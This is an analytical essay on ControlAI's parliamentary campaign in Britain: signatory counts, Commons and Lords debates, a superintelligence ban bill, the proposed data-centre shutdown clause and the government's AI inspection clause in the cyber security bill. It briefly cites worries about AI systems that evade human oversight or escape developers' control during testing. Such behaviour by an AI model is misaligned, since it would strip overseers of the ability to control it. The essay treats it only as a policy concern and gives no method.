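ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching British lawmakers in late 2024. Its staff write to politicians they have never met and ask for a meeting, where they explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction and then ask the politician to sign a short statement. ControlAI publishes the names of those who sign and encourages them to speak in public, as Alex Sobel did in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025), an article for a Labour website. The last step is action in Parliament, such as a debate, a bill or an amendment to someone else's bill.

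ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues on the forum LessWrong that countries will not accept the burdens of preventing superintelligence unless their leaders understand the danger and believe it is real (Andrea, 2026). Most lawmakers had never heard of the danger, so somebody had to tell them. By this reasoning, a signature is mainly evidence that a briefing has worked.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the briefing. Signatories note that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have called extinction risk a global priority. They agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without departing from party policy. Signing does not commit anyone to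 supporting a ban or voting against the whip.

By 5 May 2026 ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories, according to the evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had about three full-time staff on the work and had held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign, 48.5% signed afterwards.

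That high conversion rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting. Miotti describes the campaign as starting with cold outreach to all lawmakers. Westminster and the devolved legislatures had roughly 1,700 members, so about 7% of the people ControlAI could have contacted had signed. The rate also doesn't account for all the signatures. If 48.5% of 160 meetings each produced one signature, the meetings produced 78, and the other 47 or so must have come by email or from people who had made up their minds before the meeting.

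ControlAI's public supporters contributed much less. British subscribers to its mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or at least a thousand emails per signature.

Growth seems to have slowed. California Insider reported that the total passed 100 in the second week of December 2025, about a year after the campaign began, or some eight signatures a month. The next 25 took five months, and in a July 2026 article Sobel still put the coalition at "over 125". Some of those supporters may have left office by then, since 25 of the 32 devolved signatories sat in the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, and voters elected new members to both on 7 May, two days after the count.

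### How fast is fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest they had found. Their figures cover very different kinds of support.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Signed a statement on AI regulation |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Backed the Climate and Nature Bill |
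| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a motion for a climate law |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Joined a network with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | About 3 years | Signed open letters against net zero policies |
| Results UK | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined all-party groups |
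| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months | Signed an online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Pledged their votes |

Zero Hour is the closest match to ControlAI, because it is also a small organisation that asks individual parliamentarians to back a specific position. According to the evaluation, it recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year, roughly half ControlAI's rate. But 192 of Zero Hour's 246 supporters were MPs, while ControlAI's list includes 44 MPs. Both campaigns recruited about 35 MPs a year, and Zero Hour did so with fewer parliamentary staff. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast as either.

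The evaluation's comparison of ControlAI's campaign with the Palestine pledge appears to be mistaken. It puts ControlAI's share of all parliamentarians at about 8.9%, ahead of the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. But it seems to have divided all 125 ControlAI signatories, including the 32 from devolved legislatures, by the membership of the two Westminster houses alone. The 93 Westminster signatories are about 6.6% of that membership.

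The better argument for ControlAI is that it had less to build on than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. When it started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed a climate law, adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. Before the People's Pledge began, it had a sympathetic press and a poll showing 61% support for a referendum. It is probably harder to recruit 44 MPs to an idea most of them had never heard of than to a familiar cause.

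The evaluation measures recruitment, but the evaluators recommend funding ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. That recommendation assumes that signatures will lead to policy, which they admit "remains to be seen". They also disclose that they are close to ControlAI, and they chose the campaigns they compared it with. The government did adopt the main demand of two of those campaigns, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge.

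### Could the signatories defeat the government?

With the Commons as it stood in August 2026, 84 Labour MPs would have to rebel to defeat the government. ControlAI's May list includes 25 Labour MPs, so another 59 would have to join them, plus a replacement for any of the 25 whom Burnham has since made a minister.

The figure of 84 also assumes that all 236 MPs from outside Labour vote with the rebels. For every two who are absent, one more Labour rebel is needed, so if 100 were absent, it would take 134 Labour rebels to win. Only 19 MPs from outside Labour had signed, among them three Conservatives, one Liberal Democrat and all four Plaid Cymru members, so a full opposition turnout on AI is far from certain. A Labour abstention counts half as much as a Labour vote against the government. If all 236 voted against the government and no Labour MP did, it would take 168 Labour abstentions to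 defeat it.

Research on past rebellions helps explain which Labour MPs might go that far. In *The Rejected, the Ejected, and the Dejected* (2007), Giacomo Benedetto and Simon Hix found that MPs in the 2001 to 2005 Parliament rebelled more when they had little to gain from their leaders, for instance because they had lost a ministerial job or never been offered one. In *Ideology, Grandstanding, and Strategic Party Disloyalty in the British Parliament* (2018), Jonathan Slapin and colleagues studied votes and speeches from 1992 to 2015. They found that MPs on the ideological edges of their party were loyal in opposition but rebelled more once it was in government, and drew attention to their rebellions in speeches.

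Several of ControlAI's Labour signatories fit these descriptions. John McDonnell was one of the seven MPs who lost the whip in July 2024. Rachael Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman lost it a year later, after rebelling over welfare cuts. They might well defy the whip again over AI, but the whips already expect that of them. A chief whip would worry more if loyal backbenchers who still hope for promotion signed, but those MPs have the most to lose by signing.

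The welfare rebellion shows that a large majority does not guarantee that a government can pass its bills unchanged. In June 2025 more than 120 Labour MPs, led by the chairs of select committees, signed an amendment to block the government's bill cutting disability benefits. Ministers dropped the main cut during the debate on 1 July, but 49 Labour MPs still voted against the bill. The MPs who signed won this concession because they had backed a specific text, ministers had to hold a vote within days, and constituents stood to lose money.

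MPs do not vote on ControlAI's statement. A rebellion can stop or change a government bill, but only if ministers have introduced one. Even if 84 Labour MPs joined the opposition to pass a motion demanding a law on AI testing, ministers would not have to write one.

### Debates

Westminster Hall, a second debating room for MPs, is the easiest place to get a debate. In December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, the MP for Dewsbury and Batley, led one there on AI safety. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) explains that a minister gives the final speech in these debates and that MPs cannot call a vote on the subject.

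The Lords held two debates the following month, both of which lgonza credits to ControlAI's campaign. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI controllable. According to Parallel Parliament, he cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. The transcript from Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support in his opening remarks. Both debates were questions to the government, so peers did not vote.

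Backbenchers apply for debating time in the Commons chamber to the Backbench Business Committee, which other backbenchers run. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed the statement, got a debate there in the autumn. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced it for the evening of Monday 26 October, but Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, gave the date as Thursday 19 November.

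The November date is much more likely to be right. The committee's chamber debates usually fall on Thursdays, like the two that ministers announced in Westminster Brief's *Business of the House* (2025). Lake also told Davies that this would be the "first ever debate" on regulating advanced AI in the chamber, which he could hardly have said if he had led one three weeks earlier. The October debate was presumably postponed.

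Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". He also wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Officials have to prepare a minister for a debate like this, and advocates get a policy statement to quote afterwards. MPs can sometimes vote on a backbench motion, but the result does not bind the government.

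A backbench debate can still cause a prime minister trouble. In October 2011 MPs debated a backbench motion for a referendum on EU membership, and 81 Conservatives defied their whips to support it. The government won by 483 votes to 111. Fifteen months later David Cameron promised a referendum. The People's Pledge had recruited many of the motion's supporters, but most of those MPs had held their views for years. Cameron was also losing voters to the UK Independence Party. He could see from the vote how many of his own MPs opposed him on the issue. Debates without a vote, such as those in Westminster Hall and the Lords, put much less pressure on a prime minister.

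### Sobel's superintelligence bill

ControlAI's lawyers drafted a bill before the group had anyone to introduce it. The group presented the bill to the prime minister's office, then advertised on its website for an MP who would "field it". It also published an endorsement from the actor Stephen Fry urging MPs to come forward.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher up to ten minutes to make the case for a new law at a busy time of day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion between a ministerial statement on online safety and the government's Health Bill, when far more MPs and journalists are around than on a Friday. Another MP may speak against the motion for ten minutes and force a vote. If the House agrees to the motion, the bill has its first reading and the MP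 names a day for the second.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill defines superintelligence by the serious damage it could do to national security because of its ability to get around the authorities or make them ineffective. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict work leading to such systems. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and ministers would have to seek a global ban.

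This goes much further than a duty to test models before release. A ban on a system that doesn't exist yet also has to cover the research that might produce it, because once anyone could confirm that a model met the definition, it might be too late to enforce the law. The monitoring powers are therefore probably the most important part of the bill, and the part existing companies would notice first. Sobel's speech was mostly about the danger of a superintelligent system, which he compared to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

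Ministers had turned the bill down before he stood up to speak. At lunchtime that day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was leaving room for narrower measures on threats to national security.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to reconsider. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter went further than the pledge by explicitly backing a ban on superintelligence. It also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

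In November, Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, which was close to what the letter's signatories wanted on the G20. He credited the AI Security Institute, other leaders and the AI companies, not the letter. The letter may have helped to make the subject respectable, but it did not get the signatories the law they had asked for.

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, the fourth of the 13 Fridays that the Commons had set aside for private members' bills in an order reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). MPs almost certainly did not debate it, since Lake's debate six days later was the chamber's first on regulating advanced AI.

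The rules for these Fridays make that outcome normal. At the start of a session, 20 MPs win a ballot that gives them first choice of dates, and they take most of the early slots. Bills under the Ten Minute Rule come after theirs. When time runs out at 2.30pm, a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and each can still move forward unless an MP shouts "Object". A single objection, often from a government whip, delays the bill until another Friday, and the MP doesn't have to give a reason.

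Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill stalled in 2025. MPs debated it that January without reaching a decision. When it came back, someone shouted "Object", and its next date was in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief. Zero Hour had signed up 192 MPs since 2020, more than four times as many as ControlAI.

In a typical session since 2010, roughly one in twenty private members' bills has become law, and the share is lower for those introduced under the Ten Minute Rule. Nearly all the successful ones have had government support. Some have been important, such as the Abortion Act 1967, but that bill needed extra time, which Harold Wilson's ministers gave it though they were officially neutral. Sobel can name another Friday for his bill, and the session has nine for such bills after 13 November, the last on 19 March 2027. More Fridays are unlikely to help if ministers oppose the bill, as they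 do now.

The Lords offers backbenchers more time, but a bill still has to get through the Commons. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, took an AI regulation bill through the Lords in the spring of 2024, but it died when the prime minister called an election. He introduced another on 4 March 2025. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows no progress after that. Holmes's proposal for a new AI regulator was far more conventional than banning superintelligence and still stalled, so the failure of Sobel's bill is probably weak evidence of how MPs would judge its contents.

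### From signatures to a government bill

A sceptic could say that all of this takes little effort or political risk. An MP who signs a statement pleases some constituents, annoys almost nobody and spends an hour on it at most. ControlAI's supporters can answer, with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign as their best evidence, that a private campaign sometimes becomes a government bill, and that ministers are more willing to introduce one if they can see cross-party support.

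Friends of the Earth drafted a bill that would make governments cut carbon emissions every year, and three MPs from different parties presented it to Parliament in spring 2005. That May, the group launched the Big Ask campaign with the singer Thom Yorke. The campaign then asked MPs to sign an early day motion supporting the bill. These are formal motions that the House almost never debates, and MPs sign hundreds a year. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, 64% of the House, eventually signed. A climate bill appeared in the Queen's Speech in November 2006 and became the Climate Change Act two years later.

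So a major law can follow signatures that commit MPs to little. Signing an early day motion is, if anything, a weaker commitment than having one's face on ControlAI's website. But the Big Ask had much more support within the governing party. Only 291 MPs sat outside the Labour Party after the 2005 election, so at least 121 of the 412 signatories must have been Labour members. Tony Blair's majority was 66, and about 34 rebels could have wiped it out. The Big Ask had recruited more than three times as many Labour MPs as it would have taken to defeat the government, while ControlAI has recruited less than a third of the number it would need.

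Even with the signatures, the campaign had help from senior politicians. Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, was using the environment to change his party's image, and in September 2006 he joined Friends of the Earth in calling for the bill. David Miliband, who became environment secretary in May 2006, wanted a stronger climate policy anyway. *Explaining Radical Policy Change* (2014), by Neil Carter and Michael Jacobs, attributes the change largely to competition between the parties and to the work of Miliband and his brother Ed, who took the bill through its final stages. Jacobs had advised Gordon Brown on the subject and might be inclined to credit ministers, but the timing supports him, because most of the signatures were useful only once Labour risked looking slower to act than the Conservatives.

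Friends of the Earth also gave ministers a request they could accept. The government already had targets for cutting emissions and was on course to miss one of them, and the campaign wanted a law requiring it to meet them. Ministers replaced the proposed annual cuts with five-year carbon budgets, which they found easier to accept, and adopted the rest of the proposal. ControlAI makes a similar request in its original statement, asking Labour to deliver the binding rules promised in its manifesto. Sobel's bill would impose a ban that ministers never promised and have already rejected. If the signatures do help bring about a government bill, it is more likely to contain a testing duty than a ban on superintelligence.

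## Amending a government bill in Westminster

Ministers who won't introduce an AI bill still introduce dozens of others, and each comes with parliamentary time and the governing party's votes. Advocates can try to add an AI clause to one of these bills, so that it can become law without its own place in the legislative programme. Even if the amendment fails, a minister will have had to respond to a specific text.

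Both Houses expect amendments to be relevant to what a bill already does, so advocates need a bill on a suitable subject. A duty to safety-test frontier models would not fit a bill on school meals, however many MPs supported it. Advocates then draft a clause and find an MP to table (formally submit) it, with co-sponsors from several parties so that whips can't dismiss it as an opposition stunt. Next, they try to persuade the minister to accept the clause or offer an alternative. If that fails, a peer can table a similar clause in the Lords, where the government has no majority.

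### A cyber security bill with room for AI

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025. Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes it as the first major overhaul of British cyber security law in almost a decade. The bill amends 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services such as energy, water and health to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. It extends these duties to data centres, to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and to "critical suppliers" that essential services depend on. Companies would have to notify regulators within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

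Ministers were thinking mainly of hackers, but data centres run AI models, and essential services increasingly use those models. A clause about AI endangering these services' computer systems would therefore be relevant to the bill, but one about AI helping someone make a biological weapon probably wouldn't be. Advocates who try to amend a government bill have to fit their concerns to its subject.

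In January, PauseAI UK (2026) sent MPs written evidence on the bill, highlighting the risks of "autonomous and adaptive systems". In a question published by UK Parliament, an MP asked Narayan on 18 March whether the bill's reporting rules would capture new kinds of failure in "autonomous or adaptive machine learning systems". Amendment 6, which had appeared by June, used much the same phrase. It would have required the team that receives incident reports to share technical information with the AI Security Institute within 72 hours if such a system was materially involved. The similar wording hints that PauseAI UK's evidence had some influence, though British officials had been describing AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous" since at least 2023.

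### Sobel's shutdown clause

Alex Sobel tabled a much more ambitious amendment on 18 March, the day of that question. New clause 12 (NC12), *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), proposed letting ministers shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency.

Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of the computer systems the bill protects, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". The clause defines this as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. It would not matter whether a person was directing the AI or it was acting by itself.

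Much of the clause is about preparing for a shutdown. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, give ministers a secure way to send one, and hold regular drills. Breaking these rules would be a crime. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report what had happened and take steps to stop it from happening again before reopening, and ministers would have to explain their order to Parliament within seven days. If ministers stepped in because they suspected an operator of breaking the rules, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation. Ministers would also have to report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

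The clause applies to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. A company's unreleased model would usually not qualify, so ministers could not use the power if such a model escaped the company's control during testing, which is one of the cases that worry ControlAI most. The clause would also do little about a model running in Texas. Sobel correctly told MPs that the government can regulate data centres in Britain, but most frontier models run mainly on computers elsewhere.

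NC12 was also less demanding than it looks. It provides that regulations "may" give ministers the shutdown powers, so a government could have accepted the clause and never created those powers. Only the six-monthly reports and some guidance for public authorities would have been compulsory. The drafting was probably sensible, since ministers find it easier to accept a power than a duty.

Eleven MPs co-sponsored the clause: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. The Labour sponsors included John McDonnell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman, all known rebels. One of the Conservatives, George Freeman, is a former science minister. At least four of the eleven had signed ControlAI's statement.

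The clause came up at report stage in the Commons on 16 June. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs debated it together with some 20 other new clauses, on subjects ranging from supermarkets to Chinese-made components. Sobel said he had waited in the chamber for two hours before his turn to speak. MPs usually vote on only a few of the backbench clauses, and Sobel had far fewer than the 80 or so Labour rebels he would have needed to win. Ministers did not adopt his proposal, and the bill went to the Lords without a shutdown power.

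### Peers take up the AI amendments

Amendments generally get a better hearing in the Lords. Peers can debate any amendment a member tables, whereas in the Commons the Speaker selects which amendments are debated and the government usually limits the time. But the Lords considered the details of the cyber bill in Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber and doesn't vote. An amendment passes there only if nobody objects, so a minister can stop any amendment. Peers use this stage to find out what the government thinks, and they bring their best amendments back at report stage, when they can vote.

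The shortest AI amendment might have had the largest effect. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baroness Kidron, a Crossbencher, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, to add "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service. The addition would have placed AI developers under the bill's security and reporting duties. Kidron and Clement-Jones called this a probing amendment, meant to establish whether the definition already covered large language models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

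Other amendments would have given the AI Security Institute more work. Lord Tarassenko, a Crossbencher and engineer, wanted digital companies that rely on AI to follow its guidance. The bill exempts most small companies from the rules, but Kidron wanted the institute to be able to bring small but dangerous providers under them. Clement-Jones went furthest, proposing a new clause on the institute's "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). That would have made the institute something like a regulator, which ministers have avoided.

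The government turned down the AI amendments around the start of September. On 7 September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers were still calling for emergency powers to switch off dangerous systems.

Ministers had meanwhile been adding powers of their own. In late August, Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that ministers might stop essential services from buying from risky suppliers. Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, tabled the necessary clauses in Grand Committee. The clauses would let ministers order certain organisations to stop using, remove or disable a product from a supplier in any country if its use could threaten national security.

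Lloyd's clauses are not specifically about AI, but they could do part of what Sobel wanted. Under them, a minister could order a power company or hospital to stop using a model, but could not switch the model off. Sobel would have made ministers explain a shutdown to Parliament within a week, whereas Lloyd's clauses would let them forbid the organisation receiving an order from revealing that it exists.

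### The government's own AI clause

On 12 October, Narayan told the Commons in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". His examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI risk within organisations, and investigating incidents so that others could learn from them. He promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defined loss of control as a situation in which autonomous systems "evade human oversight". This is similar to the wording of NC12, which had called for reports on systems that could "escape human oversight".

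The government tabled its AI clause a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as helping the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Both descriptions could be right, since investigating an incident is hard without access to the model that caused it.

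| | Sobel's NC12 | The government's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Ministers could close data centres or switch off AI systems running in them | No shutdown power reported |
| Inspection and testing | Emergency drills for data centres, but no testing of models | Ministers could inspect companies, test their systems and make developers test models |
| When it applies | In an emergency that poses a catastrophic risk | When ministers want to understand or prevent AI-related cyber incidents |
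| Who must comply | Mainly data centre operators | AI developers, including foreign ones |
| Penalties | A criminal offence, with powers to close premises | Sanctions for developers that do not comply |
| Next step | Regulations, if ministers choose to make them | Consultation with industry, then regulations |

The government's clause leaves out Sobel's main power and adds others he had not asked for, so it is not a weaker version of NC12. It is closer in substance to Clement-Jones's proposal for inspection and enforcement, which ministers had turned down less than two months earlier, and it has a similar stated purpose to Amendment 6.

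The clause could also create a limited legal duty to test frontier models. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre used a model, the bill could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. Ministers could then require tests of a model already in use, or perhaps one about to be used. But developers would not have to test every frontier model or pass a test before releasing one. The clause is therefore compatible, if only narrowly, with Jonathan Reynolds's opposition in December to compulsory independent testing before release.

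### A week to examine the clause

Smith mainly objects that the government tabled the clause just before report stage in the Lords, which she calls the last substantive chance to amend the bill. She expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine the clause, which she regards as Britain's first power to regulate AI in general.

She has a point. MPs had finished their line-by-line examination of the bill months before the clause existed, and so had the Lords Grand Committee. Much of the earlier debate might have been different if members had known about the clause. In August, for example, Lord Ravensdale proposed that regulators should not be able to designate a company as a critical supplier merely because it served one important customer. This was then a technical question about IT contractors, but after 19 October it could determine which AI developers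 ministers would be able to inspect.

Clauses that leave the details to regulations particularly need this examination. The Lords committee that reviews such powers had already criticised the bill for letting ministers change parts of the Act by regulation, and Clement-Jones had tabled amendments in response. Consulting industry after the bill passes will help with the details, but it cannot change how much power Parliament has given ministers. Narayan had promised to work through proposals with parliamentarians only a week before the clause appeared.

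Late government clauses are awkward for advocates, because they are also one of the main ways advocates win. Ministers spend the earlier stages considering an amendment, so the government's version arrives late, and the alternative is often no clause at all. But advocates who want ministers to have strong powers over AI should also want Parliament to check that those powers work, and a week is very little time for that.

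After report stage, the bill returned to the Commons with at least 108 Lords amendments, presumably including the AI clause, since peers had been asking for something like it. MPs considered the amendments on 24 November. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs rejected Amendment 108 by 260 votes to 98. The 260 included 258 Labour MPs, and no Labour MP voted to keep the amendment. Ministers rarely ask the Commons to reject their own amendments, so peers had probably passed Amendment 108 against the government's wishes.

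The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter reported that peers would consider the Commons' response on 7 December. Unless MPs changed the AI clause, it should survive whatever peers decide, because an amendment normally can no longer be changed once both Houses have agreed to it.

### Why ministers changed their minds

The government rejected AI amendments around the start of September and tabled its own on 19 October. At least four things might explain the change: pressure from advocates and their allies in Parliament, a summer of incidents involving AI agents, a new prime minister, and advice from security officials.

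The change of prime minister explains the least by itself, because Burnham took office in July and his government rejected the amendments in September. But he did change who was in charge of AI policy. He abolished the science department, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that within days peers used an urgent question to ask what this meant for AI. By October the Cabinet Office was making the announcements, and a taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, was reporting directly to Burnham. A prime minister's own unit can move faster than a department, which may be why the clause took only weeks.

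Incidents and security advice fit the timing better. Narayan had warned MPs on 7 September that AI agents could increasingly act on their own, and his October statement announced plans for responding when agents cause serious harm. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on defending against hackers, issued the October announcement with the Cabinet Office. The government's clause also looks like something these two bodies would want, since investigators need to inspect a model after an incident, whereas campaigners are more likely to think of a kill switch.

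Narayan's statement suggests another reason for the delay. He told MPs that ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the American government to "retain" the institute's access to models before release, and that the institute was now testing the latest ones. If officials feared that new legal powers would threaten that access, they had a reason to secure it before tabling the clause. This is a guess, but it fits the order of events.

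Another of the measures that Telecompaper reported in October strengthens the case that parliamentary pressure led to the AI clause. Britain would share information under the bill only with authorities in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In June the Conservative Iain Duncan Smith had tabled an amendment to stop Britain from sharing such information with countries that do not guarantee a fair trial, and he had China particularly in mind. Rogue AI cannot explain that concession, and it looks as though ministers were settling several arguments with Parliament in the week before peers could first defeat them. But report stage was also the last convenient moment to add anything to the bill, so ministers who wanted the AI clause for their own reasons would have tabled it then too.

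In their study of 12 government bills, Russell, Gover and Wollter found that this kind of concession is common. They grouped amendments on the same issue and followed each issue from stage to stage to see when a minister's amendment responded to an earlier one from someone else. By a simple count of whose amendments passed, Sobel, Kidron and Clement-Jones achieved nothing on AI in the cyber bill, since ministers rejected all their proposals.

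The method is less useful for separating pressure from coincidence. A researcher who applied it to the cyber bill would find NC12 in March, the peers' amendments in August and a government clause in October, and would probably count the clause as a response to Parliament. But Sobel and the security officials may have been responding to the same improvements in AI. The researchers also interviewed people who had worked on the bills, and similar interviews would be needed to settle what happened in October.

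Most likely, incidents and security advice gave ministers a reason to act, and ministers saw from the amendments that they could use this bill. Without the advocates, the government might well have sought similar powers, but perhaps in a later bill that it had not yet written. It would probably have kept refusing without the security case. The advocates had the least influence on the contents, since ministers took up neither the shutdown power nor the idea of making the AI Security Institute a regulator.

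### Kidron's copyright amendments

The Lords had pushed much harder on AI the year before and got less. The Data (Use and Access) Bill of 2024 mainly covered how organisations share and use data. At the time, ministers preferred to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. Kidron, a former film director, used the bill to demand that developers obey British copyright law and disclose the work they had trained on. Elton John and many other artists supported her.

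Peers backed Kidron's clauses by 145 votes to 126 in January 2025, and the government removed them in the Commons. In May the Lords voted for a new version by 272 to 125. MPs rejected it on the grounds that it would cost public money. By convention, peers do not insist on an amendment that the Commons has refused for that reason, but they can send back a different one. Kidron rewrote hers, and the Lords backed her three more times, by 287 to 118, 242 to 116 and 221 to 116.

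Peers also kept changing the wording so that the bill would not fall. It would have fallen if both Houses had insisted on their positions on the same amendment without offering an alternative. Ministers could not have used the Parliament Acts to rescue it because it had started in the Lords. Kidron's supporters could therefore have killed the bill and made ministers start again in the Commons.

Most peers think an unelected House should eventually give way, and on 11 June the Lords did. After five defeats, the government had accepted a legal duty to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months, with a progress statement in between. The Act does not require developers to disclose what they train on. The fight may have had more effect outside the Act, because ministers had backed away from their original preference by the time the report was due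 in March 2026. The artists' public campaign probably deserves as much credit for that as the votes in the Lords.

On the cyber bill, peers got a government clause before they had a chance to vote on AI. The main difference from Kidron's amendment was what ministers wanted. She was asking them to impose costs on AI companies that they hoped would invest in Britain. No security agency was pressing them to agree, and there was no rebellion on their own side. When her amendment reached the Commons in May 2025, MPs voted it down by 297 to 168.

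## Rapporteurs and committees in the European Parliament

Ministers don't sit in the European Parliament, so they can't vote down a clause there. Each bill has a rapporteur, who negotiates for Parliament, and shadow rapporteurs, who follow the bill for the other political groups. By spring 2023 the AI Act had two rapporteurs and at least eight shadows. A clause that most of these negotiators supported was likely to end up in Parliament's position. A pledge from a hundred other MEPs would have changed little unless it persuaded one of the negotiators.

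### From committee to plenary

Parliament first refers a proposal to a committee. Several committees wanted responsibility for the AI Act, and they argued over it until December 2021, eight months after the Commission proposed it. Parliament's leaders then gave it jointly to the committees on the internal market and civil liberties. Other committees, such as legal affairs, could mostly only give opinions. Advocates have little say in the choice of committee, but they can work out which one is likely to get a proposal and start meeting its members.

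The political groups then bid for the rapporteurship. Each group gets points according to its size and spends them on the bills it wants most. For the AI Act, Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, became rapporteur for the internal market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for the civil liberties committee. The other groups name their shadow rapporteurs at about the same time. Evidence is most useful at this stage, because these MEPs have to learn the subject quickly and may not yet have taken a public position.

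Next, the rapporteurs publish a draft report with their proposed changes, and other MEPs table amendments. Advocates now need to supply the legal wording they want, because an MEP with a few assistants can table a finished clause the same day, but someone would first have to turn a general worry about AI into law. Benifei and Tudorache published their draft in April 2022, and by June MEPs had tabled more than 3,000 amendments. A new request made after the amendment deadline is normally too late, because the negotiators have no amendment to build on.

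The rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs merge the amendments into compromises in closed meetings that can go on for months. Between meetings, an advocate who knows a shadow can suggest a replacement sentence or find out what another group would accept. The committee then votes on the compromises, and each one it adopts replaces the amendments it covers.

In plenary, only the committee, a political group or at least 36 MEPs can propose further changes, so the plenary stage is very late to ask for anything new. In June 2023 the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) tried and failed at this stage to loosen the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition. Advocates can still help by persuading MEPs to vote for the whole text. Just before the committee vote, Benifei told Agence Europe that a large plenary majority would give Parliament "a strong and clear mandate" for its negotiations with governments.

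### Loyalty to a group and to a party at home

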